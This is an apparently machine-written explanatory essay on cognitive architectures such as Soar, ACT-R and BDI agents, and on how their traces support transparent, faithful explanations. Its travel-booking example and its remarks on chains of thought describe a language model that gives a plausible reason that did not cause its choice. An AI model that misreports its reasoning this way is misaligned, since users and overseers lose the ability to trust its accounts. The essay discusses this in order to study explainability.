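# Cognitive architectures as a route to transparent and explainable AI

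## What a cognitive architecture is, and what it means for an AI to be transparent

A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind, specifying which memories it has, how perception fills them, how it chooses what to do next and how a choice turns into action. Researchers have built them since the 1970s, some to model how people think and some to make software that can handle many kinds of task. Advocates also see a safety benefit. They argue that if goals, beliefs, options and choices each have a known place in a system, a person can query the system about why it acted and get an answer from its own records. The large language models behind current chatbots have no such layout. Each is an end-to-end network, a neural network that developers train as one piece from input to output, without assigning any part in advance to goals, plans or choice.

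### Fixed structure and changeable knowledge

Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, define an architecture as whatever stays constant in an agent over time and across tasks. That normally includes the short-term and long-term memories, the format of their contents, and the processes that use and change those contents, including learning. The contents themselves are not part of the architecture, just as furniture is not part of a building. Architectures differ in how much they build in. One may have a built-in planner, while another leaves planning to rules that a programmer writes or the agent learns. An observer who knows the architecture therefore knows where to look for the agent's goal, but must inspect the contents of memory to find out what that goal is at a given moment.

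A cognitive architecture constrains a program much more than an ordinary software architecture does. Langley (2017) points out in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures* that cognitive architectures make strong assumptions about how a mind represents and processes information, and that they usually come with their own programming languages. The modules of a cognitive architecture read and write the same memories. Working memory is a short-term store of the agent's current beliefs, perceptions and goals. Long-term memory holds more stable material, such as facts and skills. Skills are most often stored as production rules, which are if-then rules that fire when their conditions match working memory. The agent repeatedly matches its rules against working memory, selects among those that match and carries out the selection.

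A goal is a state of affairs that the agent tries to bring about. A plan, for Langley and colleagues, is an at least partly ordered set of actions, together with their expected effects and how those effects make later actions possible. A plan can be incomplete and can branch. Deliberation means comparing options and choosing among them before acting. A purely reactive agent instead picks its next action directly from the current situation, which works well when things change fast but requires ready-made rules for a great many situations. Deliberation needs fewer such rules but a more accurate model of what actions do. An action can be a physical movement, a command to another program or, in this literature, an internal step such as fetching a fact from memory.

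### One request, handled two ways

Suppose someone asks a travel assistant to get them to Leeds by noon tomorrow. The timetable offers three journeys. A coach arrives at 12:20. A direct train arrives at 11:15 and costs £70. A train with a change at Doncaster arrives at 11:25 and costs £38.

An assistant with a cognitive architecture would first write into working memory the goal of getting the user to Leeds before 12:00, then add the three journeys as options. According to Langley and colleagues, most architectures first check which options are allowable and then select among those that remain, often by a numeric score. Here the check removes the coach, which misses the deadline. A production rule then selects the £38 train because its fare is lower, and the assistant sends the booking. Each step leaves an entry in the trace, the stored record of the agent's states, options, choices and actions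 during a run. The user might then ask why the assistant did not book the direct train. This is a contrastive question, which has the form "why did you do this instead of that?", and the program can look up the answer in the trace. Both trains met the deadline, and the fare rule decided between them. A user with a heavy suitcase may have preferred the direct train, and an engineer can see from the answer which rule to change.

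An end-to-end network receives the same sentence and timetable as numbers, and layers of learned weights transform them into a command to book the same £38 train. Some of the intermediate numbers may function as a deadline check or a fare comparison, but nobody designed them to, and finding them takes research. Engineers can keep a complete log of the numbers here too, but they can't read the reasons for the booking from it. The user can ask the network why it chose that train and get a fluent answer, but that answer comes from further computation, and nothing in the design guarantees that it describes the computation that booked the ticket. Many language models also write a chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer, but researchers dispute how far that text reports what caused the answer.

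The example favors the architecture a little because the timetable arrives as a clean table. Symbolic architectures, which store knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, tend to need their input in that form. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) found that such systems have limited perception and often take typed-in data as their only source of information. If the user had sent a photograph of a departures board, the assistant would have needed another component, probably a learned one, to read it, and the readable part of the trace would have begun only with that component's output.

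### Transparency, explanation, faithfulness and justification

People often use transparency, explanation, faithfulness and justification as if they meant the same thing. Transparency is the degree to which an observer can see how a system reaches its decisions. An explanation is an answer to a person's question about why the system acted as it did. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation or a record describes what actually caused the behaviour. Justification concerns the grounds that make a rule or a decision a good one. The literature on cognitive architectures does not always separate these terms. For example, Langley and colleagues write of the "justification or explanation" of an agent's decisions in terms of the cognitive steps that led to them. Those steps can show how the agent reached a decision without showing that the decision was good.

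Suppose the travel assistant has one more rule, which forbids any change at Doncaster. An engineer added it during track works that ended two years ago, and nobody removed it. The assistant now books the £70 train. Asked why, it answers that the cheaper journey changes at Doncaster and that a rule excludes such journeys. The system is transparent because anyone can inspect the rule, and its explanation is faithful because it describes exactly what happened. But the booking is unjustified, because the reason for the rule no longer exists. Now suppose that the end-to-end network books the £38 train only because that train came first in the list, then writes that it chose the cheapest journey arriving before noon. That is a good reason to book the train, but it isn't why the network booked it. A user who saw only the two answers would probably trust the network's more.

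Even a faithful trace is limited by what the agent can remember. Langley and colleagues note that an agent cannot directly remember outside events or its own physical movements, only the internal structures that describe them. If the vision component mistakes a 3 for an 8, the trace will correctly record that the agent reasoned from an 8. An engineer would find no error in the reasoning and would have to check the camera image.

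### From think-aloud protocols to unified theories

The field grew out of a method for studying people. In the 1960s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had people talk aloud while they proved theorems or chose a chess move, transcribed what they said and tried to write programs that matched the behaviour in detail. *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) defines protocol analysis as inferring the information processes a person uses from what the person says while solving a problem. It also describes a program, PAS-I, that attempts part of this by working out from the transcript how the speaker's knowledge changes. On that definition, speech is evidence from which the analyst must infer the thinking, and the same caution seems right for machines that talk about their own decisions. Newell and Simon concluded that people solve unfamiliar problems by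 searching a problem space, which means trying operators that lead from one state to another until they reach one that satisfies the goal. They published the theory at length in 1972, and production systems, programs made of if-then rules, soon gave researchers a way to run models of this kind.

In 1973 Newell complained that researchers were testing one small question at a time and called for single theories that would cover many findings. John Anderson's ACT family, which became ACT-R, dates from the late 1970s. *Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) presents the 1983 version as an elaboration of Newell and Simon's framework, with the production rule as its central concept and an added notion of strength to account for improvement with practice. Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar from the early 1980s. ACT-R researchers mostly fit their models to human reaction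 times and error rates, while Soar's builders have cared more about working agents, such as simulated fighter pilots for military training. Newell's book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) linked the two ambitions by treating a cognitive architecture as the form that a unified theory of the mind should take. A symposium in 2013 started a search for common ground, and in 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom published a "standard model of the mind", now called the Common Model of Cognition, which drew on ACT-R, Soar and a newer architecture, Sigma.

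### The Common Model of Cognition

The Common Model is too abstract to run as a program. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an evolving consensus about what an architecture for humanlike cognition must contain. Working memory is at the centre, surrounded by a procedural memory for skills, a declarative memory for facts, and modules for perception and movement. The procedural and declarative memories are long-term, and both have learning mechanisms. On each cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds in humans, procedural memory tests the contents of working memory and selects a single action that changes them. Many processes run in parallel within the modules, but the model produces behaviour one step at a time. Sixteen assumptions specify details of this kind.

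The Common Model assumes that complex behaviour arises from a sequence of cycles, so it has no separate module for planning. An engineer who wants to see a plan must follow working memory from one cycle to the next, which makes this trace as important to an observer as the diagram of the modules.

The agent itself can inspect even less. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) suggests how an agent could reason about its own thinking, including to explain itself. The proposal does not let other modules examine the contents of long-term memory. The agent can reason only about what reaches working memory, so it cannot read its own rules, although an engineer with the source files can. To give the agent more to reason about, the proposal adds signals about the state of each module, a way of representing imagined situations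 without confusing them with the present, and an episodic memory that stores past contents of working memory. Of the three parent architectures, only Soar has a separate episodic memory. ACT-R and Sigma support some of the same functions through their single declarative memory.

They illustrate the idea with a one-armed robot that puts leftovers in a refrigerator, opening and closing the door for each item. When its instructor tells it to improve, it recalls the trace of its behaviour, notices that it keeps returning to the same state of the world, and learns not to close the door while items remain. This is a worked illustration, not an experiment, so it shows only what the design permits. The robot uses the trace to improve, but it could presumably also use it to explain why it kept closing the door.

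The authority of this consensus is open to question. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord object that the model has a glaring omission and relies on too low a standard of evidence for convergence. The shared origins of the three architectures are an independent reason for the second worry. Rosenbloom helped build both Soar and Sigma, and Anderson started from Newell and Simon's work, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated architectures would be. Rosenbloom and colleagues themselves say there is not yet a consensus on proposed extensions for emotion and metacognition.

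### How many architectures there are, and of what kinds

Soar and ACT-R are two of around three hundred cognitive architectures, by Kotseruba and Tsotsos's estimate in the January 2018 revision of their survey. The survey examines 84 in detail, generally those with a working implementation, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications. It counts 49 of the 84 as active, based on a recent publication or recent online activity. These figures describe the field around 2016, when very few of the architectures used deep learning, even for vision. *The computational evolution of cognitive architectures* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2025) extends the account to the recent merging of older methods with deep learning.

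The survey sorts architectures by how they represent knowledge. Symbolic architectures manipulate explicit symbols by rules, and they plan and reason well but handle perception and change badly. Emergent ones resemble neural networks and learn more easily, but Kotseruba and Tsotsos say that they lose transparency because knowledge is spread through the network rather than held in separate symbols. Hybrid architectures combine the two and form the largest group. Only 34 of the 84 architectures came with a label from their own authors, and earlier surveys give conflicting labels even to Soar and ACT-R. Kotseruba and Tsotsos class both as hybrids, since each mixes rules with numbers such as activation values or learned preferences. So even the best-known "symbolic" systems contain numbers that a person can read without knowing what produced them.

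### Four positions and five questions

One camp defends symbolic architectures in the tradition of Soar and ACT-R, including the numerical components these have since added. A second builds BDI agents, whose programs work in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Laird would call such frameworks toolkits, not cognitive architectures, but they also aim to make reasons explicit. A third camp keeps an explicit structure but fills it with learned parts. These researchers most often build language agents, which are programs that call a large language model within a loop that has memory, tools and actions. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) describes such agents as a rediscovery of the structure of Soar and ACT-R. The fourth camp leaves the network whole and studies its internal computations, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*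 (2026) offers this camp some encouragement, since it reports that language models develop modular organisation under pressures different from those that shaped the human mind. However, researchers still have to find and label the modules that emerge in training.

These camps disagree on five questions. Does the visible record show what caused an action? Do explanations help the people who receive them? Does a system stay readable as it grows, learns and perceives more of the world? What can we prove about an agent whose decisions are explicit? And how much capability does a system lose by having an explicit structure?

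## The case for architectures that keep a readable record: Soar and ACT-R

The symbolic camp bases its case for transparency on the way people already explain one another. A person who explains why she left a meeting early will usually mention something she wanted, something she believed and perhaps an alternative she rejected. Advocates of architectures like Soar and ACT-R claim that their systems' records can support answers of the same kind, for three reasons:

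1. The parts of the architecture match the categories that people use for minds, such as goals and beliefs.
2. The contents of those parts are symbols with stable meanings, so an entry such as "jug empty" means the same thing whenever it appears.
3. The process that makes the decision also makes the record. The program acts on the same entries that an observer later reads.

*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) turns the argument into a list of requirements. An explainable agent should be able to state the alternatives it considered while planning, why it chose among them as it did, and what it expected from each. It should also report its actions at the level of detail the listener wants, and explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. To do this, it needs an episodic memory that stores states, options and reasons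 as they occur. These requirements are slightly weaker than those of the argument above, because the agent need not use human concepts internally as long as it can report in terms of beliefs, goals and activities. Langley and colleagues knew of no system that met them all.

### One decision in Soar

Soar builds on Newell and Simon's account of problem solving, in which operators lead from one state to another. An operator might fill a jug or send a command to a motor. According to Soar's manual, the design is based on the hypothesis that all deliberate goal-oriented behaviour consists of selecting operators and applying them to states.

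A decision begins when data from sensors enters working memory. In the elaboration step, every rule that matches the new contents fires and adds its inferences. For example, a rule might infer that a jug is empty because it contains zero gallons. Soar withdraws that inference automatically once the jug contains water. Other rules then propose operators that suit the situation. Still others compare the proposals and create preferences, which can be absolute ("never choose this") or relative ("this is better than that"). Soar's decision procedure, which is the same for every program, uses these preferences to select one operator. Rules that match the selected operator then apply it, either by changing the state directly or by sending a command to the outside world.

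Soar's decision procedure writes the name of the selected operator into working memory, and Soar's manual specifies that no rule can create, remove or modify that entry directly. This restriction is the best evidence that the process that makes the decision also makes the record. The rules that carry out the action fire because they match this entry, so a programmer can't write a rule that makes Soar record one choice and apply another. However, the protection covers only a few entries that the architecture creates. A programmer could add a rule that writes "reason: safety" into working memory after every choice, and Soar wouldn't check whether safety had played any part.

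### Two jugs and a trace

A standard exercise for Soar involves a three-gallon jug, a five-gallon jug and an unlimited supply of water. The goal is to have exactly one gallon in the smaller jug. The program can fill a jug, empty it, or pour one jug into the other until the first is empty or the second is full.

Soar's *Part V*, a tutorial on planning and learning, starts from a version of the program that marks all its proposed moves, or operators, as "indifferent", so Soar picks among them at random. Without that mark, Soar has two possible first moves and no basis for choosing between them, a situation known as a tie impasse. Soar then creates a substate, a temporary workspace for resolving the impasse. There, the program tries each operator on a copy of the jugs and evaluates the result.

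The following trace is a hand-made illustration based on those rules, not output from Soar. It assumes the programmer chose to evaluate each first move by the length of the shortest solution that begins with it. The last three lines omit the options considered.

```
 1  S1  state        3-gal: 0   5-gal: 0   goal: 1 gallon in 3-gal
 2  S1  proposed     O1 fill 3-gal      O2 fill 5-gal
 3  S1  preferences  O1 acceptable      O2 acceptable
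 4  S1  impasse      tie between O1 and O2; create substate S2
 5  S2  evaluate O1  goal after 4 moves
 6  S2  evaluate O2  goal after 6 moves
 7  S1  preferences  O1 better than O2
 8  S1  selected     O1; remove substate S2
 9  S1  applied      3-gal: 3   5-gal: 0
10  S1  pour 3-gal into 5-gal    3-gal: 0   5-gal: 3
11  S1  fill 3-gal               3-gal: 3   5-gal: 3
12  S1  pour 3-gal into 5-gal    3-gal: 1   5-gal: 5   goal reached
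```

If a user asks why the program filled the three-gallon jug first and not the five-gallon jug, lines 5 to 7 show that both moves can lead to the goal, but starting with the small jug takes four moves and starting with the large one takes six. If the user asks why the program didn't start by pouring, line 2 shows that no pouring operator was proposed, because the rule that proposes pouring requires water in the jug. An engineer would therefore change an evaluation rule to make the program fill the large jug first, but a proposal rule to make it consider pouring at the start.

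This explanation is mostly symbols, such as the goal, the operators and the relation "better than". It also contains two numbers, four and six, but a person can check them by counting moves.

In the earlier version of the program, the true answer to the user's question would be that Soar chose at random, but a trace might mislead the user about why. Soar's tutorial advises programmers to mark operators as indifferent only when they know that neither is better, not when they don't know which is best. If a programmer ignores this advice, the trace will look as if the programmer judged the options to be equal, when in fact the programmer didn't know which was best.

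Soar can't enforce good labels either. Its manual points out that names have almost no meaning to the architecture, and a program about blocks would run the same if the programmer called them chandeliers. Even the goal may be missing from working memory. In the manual's example program, which stacks three blocks into a tower, the goal appears only in a single rule that recognises the finished tower and stops the run, so an observer would have to read the rules to find it. The architecture makes it possible for symbols to match human categories and remain stable, but both depend on careful programming.

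Substates also complicate the record. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) lists hypothetical states among the contents of working memory, alongside perceptions and goals, so a reader must check whether a full jug belongs to the real situation or an imagined one. A programmer can also mix the two by accident. According to Soar's tutorial, if the substate copies only the top level of the jug descriptions, filling the imagined jug changes the original as well.

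### Impasses and learned rules

A tie is one of several ways a Soar program can run out of knowledge. Sometimes no rule proposes an operator, and sometimes Soar selects an operator but has no rule for applying it. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) notes that the new substate includes the type of impasse. This helps explain the program's behavior because the trace then shows where it lacked knowledge as well as where it used it. *CogRec* (2025), a recommendation system built on Soar, asks a language model for advice when it reaches an impasse.

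Soar learns from ties through a mechanism called chunking, so it doesn't have to solve the same one in every run. Soar's tutorial describes the effect as "converting deliberation into reaction". When a substate produces a result, Soar works backwards to find which facts in the original state the result depended on. It then creates a new rule with those facts as conditions and the result as its action. In the jug example, the rule would be roughly "if the goal is one gallon in the three-gallon jug, both jugs are empty, and the program has proposed filling either, prefer to fill the three-gallon jug". On the next run, this rule fires during the comparison step, so there is no impasse.

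Chunking makes the program faster but shortens its explanations. Lines 4 to 6 of the trace are missing from the second run. A user who asks why the program chose the small jug learns that a rule prefers it, and only the log of the first run shows the comparison of four moves with six. Even in the first run, Soar deletes the substate from working memory as soon as it resolves the tie, so an agent that must explain its deliberation later has to save it in some other memory. A person can still easily read one learned rule, but might struggle to read thousands.

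### How ACT-R chooses

ACT-R has a small set of buffers, each of which holds one item and connects the rule system to a specialised module. One buffer holds the current goal, another holds the fact the model last retrieved from memory, and others serve vision, hearing and movement. On each cycle, ACT-R compares its production rules with the contents of the buffers. Several rules may match, but only one fires. That rule can change a buffer or send a request to a module, for example to retrieve a fact. An observer can read the state of an ACT-R model from these few labelled buffers, which is easier than searching Soar's open-ended working memory.

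The difficulty comes when an observer asks why one matching rule fired and another didn't. Soar can compare operators with symbols such as "better than". ACT-R compares rules by utility, a number that it adjusts after each reward:

U(n) = U(n − 1) + α[R(n) − U(n − 1)]

Here U(n − 1) is the rule's old utility, R(n) is the reward it receives on the nth occasion and α is the learning rate, usually 0.2. At that rate, each reward moves the utility a fifth of the way towards the reward's value. ACT-R reduces the reward by the number of seconds between the rule's firing and the reward's arrival, so rules that lead to success sooner gain more.

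Suppose an ACT-R model of the jug puzzle has one rule that starts with the small jug, with a utility of 5, and another that starts with the large jug, with a utility of 6. ACT-R adds random noise to each utility before it picks the highest, so the weaker rule sometimes wins. This time it does. Five seconds after that rule fires, the model solves the puzzle and receives a reward of 20. The small-jug rule gets 20 − 5 = 15, and its utility rises to 5 + 0.2 × (15 − 5) = 7. The probability that ACT-R selects rule i from the matching rules is

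P(i) = exp(Uᵢ / √2s) / Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ / √2s)

where s sets the amount of noise and the sum runs over all the matching rules. If s is 0.5, the chance of starting with the small jug was about 20% before the reward and is about 80% after it.

If a user now asks why the model started with the small jug, the first part of the answer is in the symbols, which identify the goal and the two rules whose conditions matched. But the choice between those rules depended on the numbers 7 and 6, plus some noise. The 7 summarises past rewards. It doesn't record that one solution is two moves shorter than the other, and a success unrelated to the small jug would have raised it just as much. In about one run in five, the model would start with the large jug despite having the same goal, facts and rules, and only the random noise would explain the difference.

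ACT-R's memory for facts works by numbers too. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) notes that activation determines both whether a fact is available and how long it takes to retrieve. The activation A of a fact is

A = B + Σⱼ WⱼSⱼ + ε, where B = ln(Σₖ tₖ⁻ᵈ)

The base level B reflects how often and how recently the model has used the fact. Each tₖ is the time in seconds since one of those uses, and d is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. The middle term adds activation from items now in the buffers, where Wⱼ is the attention given to item j and Sⱼ is the strength of its link to the fact. The last term is noise. ACT-R retrieves the matching fact with the highest activation if that activation exceeds a threshold.

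Suppose the model tries to recall a first move it has used before. It used the small jug 400 and 100 seconds ago, and the large jug 25 seconds ago. If we ignore the other terms, the small jug has a base level of ln(0.05 + 0.10) = −1.90 and the large jug has ln(0.20) = −1.61, so the model recalls the large jug. Five minutes later, if it has used neither memory again, the values are −2.43 and −2.89, and it recalls the small jug. Its goal and rules are the same, and its choice has changed because time passed. Psychologists value this behaviour because people also forget recent one-off events sooner than repeated ones, but a user who wants a reason for the choice will find it less satisfying.

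The two architectures also differ in which information about its choices the agent can access. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* points out that ACT-R doesn't report the status of rule selection in any buffer. An engineer can print the competing rules and their utilities, but the model can't reason about them. The table separates the symbolic parts of an explanation from the numerical ones.

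| Question | Soar | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| What was the goal? | Symbols, if the programmer represented it in working memory | Symbols in the goal buffer |
| What were the options? | Symbols: the proposed operators | Symbols: the rules that matched |
| Why this option? | Symbols such as "better than", or learned numerical preferences | Utilities and noise |
| Why did this fact come to mind? | Activation, for facts in long-term memory | Activation and noise |

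The argument from symbols with stable meanings is thus strongest for a Soar program that uses neither learned preferences nor activation.

### A simulated pilot explains its mission

Even a fully symbolic trace can make a poor explanation. TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot built with Soar, fired over 6,000 rules in a typical run. Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, argues that explanations based on lists of rule firings tend to fail because they include too much detail about the program and too little about the subject or the reasons for the design. His own system, Debrief, explains a decision by returning to the moment it was made and running it again.

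During the mission, Debrief stores each operator that the programmer has marked as worth explaining, together with everything in the pilot's working memory that has changed since the previous stored event. After the mission, a user selects a type of question and points to an event. Debrief reconstructs the state at that moment and runs the pilot's decision rules on it, with the simulator disconnected. If the pilot selects the same operator, Debrief removes one item from the state and repeats the decision. An item matters if the pilot chooses differently without it. Debrief also records what the pilot chose instead, which shows the user a nearby alternative.

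In Johnson's example, the pilot intercepts an unknown aircraft and destroys it with a missile, and the user asks why the pilot started using its weapons. Debrief needed seven reruns to find the relevant facts about the target: the aircraft was the primary threat, the pilot had contact with it and knew it to be hostile, the rules of engagement permitted an attack, and the pilot had chosen its path for the intercept. Debrief also reports that under slightly different circumstances the pilot might have flown towards the aircraft to reduce the distance. If the user then asks why the pilot believed that the rules of engagement permitted an attack, Debrief answers that the pilot had identified the aircraft electronically as hostile and a surveillance plane had confirmed this.

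Debrief strongly supports the idea that a decision process can be the source of its own explanation. The program uses the stored state to repeat the decision and find out which facts made a difference, since the state itself doesn't contain the reason. It therefore needs the original decision rules in working order, as well as a log. Repeating the decision also gets around a limit of Soar, whose programs can't inspect their own rules.

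The method has gaps. Johnson reports that Debrief may miss a reason that depends on an absence, such as the lack of a second enemy, unless the programmer represents that absence explicitly. Debrief also saves the state only after the pilot has selected an operator. If the operator has already changed the facts that led to its selection, Debrief has to estimate an earlier state. Removing one fact at a time would also overlook cases in which either of two facts was enough for the decision, because the other would remain.

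Debrief could describe or explain 66 types of event, with a vocabulary of 259 words and phrases. US Naval Reserve fighter pilots tried it during development, and Johnson says they found its explanations extremely helpful for checking the agent's performance and building confidence in the agent. They often wanted to ask about the beliefs Debrief mentioned, so he added a question type for beliefs. He doesn't report any scores, the number of pilots or a comparison with other explanations. The trial is good evidence that pilots wanted such a tool, but it can't show how much Debrief improved their understanding of the agent.

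### A platoon that could report but not justify

A decade later, a US Army training game used a simpler approach. In Full Spectrum Command, a trainee officer plans an urban mission for about 120 simulated soldiers and watches them carry it out. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, describe how the trainee can then replay the mission, click on a soldier and question it. The soldiers follow a hierarchy of tasks like those that commercial game developers build. Although the game doesn't use Soar or ACT-R, it keeps the sort of explicit record that advocates of symbolic AI recommend.

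The software logs each shot, the creation of each unit and task, and every later change to them. A mission lasts 30 minutes to two hours and produces thousands or tens of thousands of entries. To answer a question, the program finds the platoon's state at that point in the replay and inserts the details into a prepared sentence. The trainee can ask about the platoon's mission, progress, organisation, number of soldiers and ammunition. In one sample answer, the second platoon's mission is to clear a building by securing the perimeter and then assaulting the building.

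All five questions ask what is happening or how the platoon has divided its work. Van Lent and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't tell a trainee why soldiers should secure the perimeter before the assault. The task hierarchy contains the order of the steps but not the reason for it, so an answer can be faithful to the program without justifying what the soldiers do. Van Lent and colleagues suggest giving the program basic principles of tactics and having it plan from them, so that it could answer deeper questions by retracing the plan.

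The system built by van Lent and colleagues doesn't handle counterfactual questions either. Langley and colleagues say that both it and Debrief do, but van Lent and colleagues state that their system runs no "what if" simulations and contrast it with Debrief on this point. Debrief does run counterfactual tests, but it generates them itself to explain what actually happened.

An early version of the game also answered questions about squads and smaller teams. The developers removed these questions, partly to keep trainees focused on platoons and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that didn't follow Army doctrine. Exposing such mismatches is one of the main benefits that advocates promise from explanations.

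There is no evidence on how well the remaining explanations worked. In a 2003 evaluation by the Army Research Institute, 60% of soldiers said the game had high training value and 18% said it had little or none, but the results did not cover the explanation system. Van Lent and colleagues planned a separate study of whether the system met users' needs.

### From mission logs to AI ethics

By 2021, advocates had extended the argument to AI ethics, which asks who should answer for a decision as well as how a system reached it. They argue that building a cognitive architecture forces designers to state which functions the system has, what each is for and how they fit together, so regulators and users can question those assumptions. Dividing the system into parts also allows explanations to suit different people. An engineer investigating discrimination can move from the whole system to a faulty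 component and then to its algorithm, while a member of the public may only want to know how personal information led to a result. Counterfactuals could help that person challenge the result without making the company reveal everything about its system.

This version of the argument relies on design documents more than on traces. A team could document the purpose and training of an end-to-end network just as carefully, but in a cognitive architecture the parts named in the document correspond to parts of the running program, so an auditor can compare the two. The advocates support this with reasoning and examples from other work, not with a test of an ethical agent. They also concede that existing architectures lack much of the common sense, emotion and continual learning they consider necessary for human-like judgement, so part of their case concerns systems that nobody has built.

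## The case for agents that explain themselves by beliefs, goals and values

Soar and ACT-R have a place in memory for beliefs and goals, but a Soar programmer can still leave the goal out. Builders of BDI agents try to prevent this by writing the program in terms of what the agent believes, wants and has decided to do. An explanation in those terms should then describe the working parts of the program. The approach draws on a philosopher's account of intention and a psychologist's study of how people explain what they do.

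*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) summarises the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention. On this account, beliefs and desires both drive action, but an intention controls conduct and forms part of a larger, incomplete plan. Someone may want both to see a film tonight and to finish a report. Once she intends to finish the report, she stops weighing the two, works out what she has to do first and turns down invitations that would get in the way. Bratman had in mind people who don't have time to reconsider everything at every moment, and software in a changing environment has much the same problem.

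*Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) builds on the psychologist Bertram Malle's finding that people give three kinds of reason for what they do. A man who went for a winter walk might say that he wanted some exercise (a desire), that he thought the wind had dropped (a belief) or that he likes snow (a valuing). For Malle, a valuing expresses a positive or negative feeling about an action or its results. In explanations of choices, it is usually a preference for one option over another.

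Winikoff and colleagues also cite evidence that people use beliefs and desires to explain the behaviour of robots. Such explanations are therefore familiar, however the robot works. The argument for BDI agents is that their programs actually contain data structures for beliefs and goals, and act on them.

### The BDI cycle

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey of work on adding learned components to these agents, distinguishes three senses of BDI: Bratman's philosophy, a logic that Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff built on it, and a family of programming languages. The logic matters most to people who want to prove what an agent will do, but the languages matter more for explanation. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) describes their common core as a library of plans, each a reasonable way to achieve a goal when the agent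 believes a certain condition holds.

In AgentSpeak, one of the best-known of these languages, a plan for getting coffee might look like this:

```
+!get_coffee : staff_card_available
    <- !get_staff_card;
       goto(kitchen);
       make_coffee(kitchen).
```

The trigger comes first, and here it is a new goal of getting coffee. The context condition follows the colon, so the agent can use this plan only if it believes that a staff card is available. The steps follow the arrow. The exclamation mark before `get_staff_card` makes it a subgoal, for which the agent needs another plan, while the other two steps are actions. The agent runs its plans in a repeating cycle:

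1. It perceives its surroundings and finds, for example, that a colleague called Ann has left her office.
2. It revises its beliefs, and deletes the belief that Ann is in.
3. It generates options. It takes an event, such as a new goal, collects the plans whose triggers match and discards those whose context conditions are false.
4. It commits to one of the remaining plans by adding it to its intentions.
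5. It executes the next step of an intention. If that step is a subgoal, the agent treats it as a new event and chooses a plan for it in a later cycle.

A plan that pursues a goal has to name the goal in its trigger, so the goal can't be left implicit in a rule, as it was in Soar's tower-building program. Plans that react to a change in belief, however, need not mention any goal. The third step also helps with explanation because it separates the plans the agent could have used from those it couldn't, which is the information needed to answer a contrastive question.

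In the full belief-desire-intention model, an agent filters its desires and turns only the realistic ones into intentions. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) notes that applications often skip this step and adopt every desire as a goal. Such a robot can explain how it pursued its tasks, but not why it chose them, because it never chose among them.

### Reasons from a goal-plan tree

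A goal-plan tree arranges a plan library as a hierarchy. Its leaves are actions, which have preconditions and effects, and every other node is a goal. Some goals require all of their children, either in a fixed order or in any order. Others require the agent to choose one child, and a condition on each child determines when the agent can choose it. Winikoff and colleagues use the example of an agent that wants coffee and has three ways to get it:

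```
get coffee (choose one)
|-- kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (in order)
|     |-- get a staff card (choose one)
|     |     |-- get own card, if the agent has one
|     |     `-- get a colleague's card, if a colleague is available
|     |-- go to the kitchen
|     `-- make coffee
|-- office coffee, if Ann is in her office (in order)
|     |-- go to Ann's office
|     |-- get a coffee pod
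|     `-- make coffee
`-- shop coffee, if the agent has money (in order)
      |-- go to the shop
      |-- pay
      `-- get coffee
```

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) answers "why did you do X?" by collecting three kinds of factors from the tree and the trace.

- Desires are the goals above X. The method leaves out goals that merely offer a choice, because the chosen option is more informative. "I wanted kitchen coffee" tells a listener more than "I wanted coffee".
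- Beliefs come from three places. The first is the preconditions of X and of the actions before it, except those that earlier actions brought about. The second is the conditions on X and on the goals above it. The third is the alternatives that the agent couldn't choose, whose failed conditions help to explain why it chose as it did.
- Valuings come from the alternatives that the agent could have chosen but didn't. For each one, the method reports that the agent preferred the option it took.

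Suppose the agent has its own staff card and some money, a colleague's card is also available, and Ann is out. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. A user asks, "Why did you get your own card?" The full answer has six factors, but only two remain if the user adds "instead of a colleague's".

| Factor | Source in the tree | In the contrastive answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Desire: to get kitchen coffee | Goal above the action | No |
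| Belief: the agent has its own card | Condition on the action | Yes |
| Belief: a staff card is available | Condition on kitchen coffee | No |
| Belief: Ann is not in her office | Failed condition on office coffee | No |
| Valuing: own card over a colleague's | Choice between cards | Yes |
| Valuing: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | Choice between kinds of coffee | No |

The "desire" in the first row is close to what Bratman would call an intention, because the agent wanted coffee and committed to getting it from the kitchen.

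Winikoff's filter reduces six factors to two by comparing the positions of the action X and the foil F, the alternative the user mentions. Let A(X) be the set of goals above X, and let c be the lowest goal above both X and F. The filter keeps the desires and conditions that belong to A(X) \ A(F), the goals above X but not above F, along with the precondition and condition of X itself. It keeps rejected alternatives only if they belong to a choice in A(X) \ A(F) or to the choice at c.

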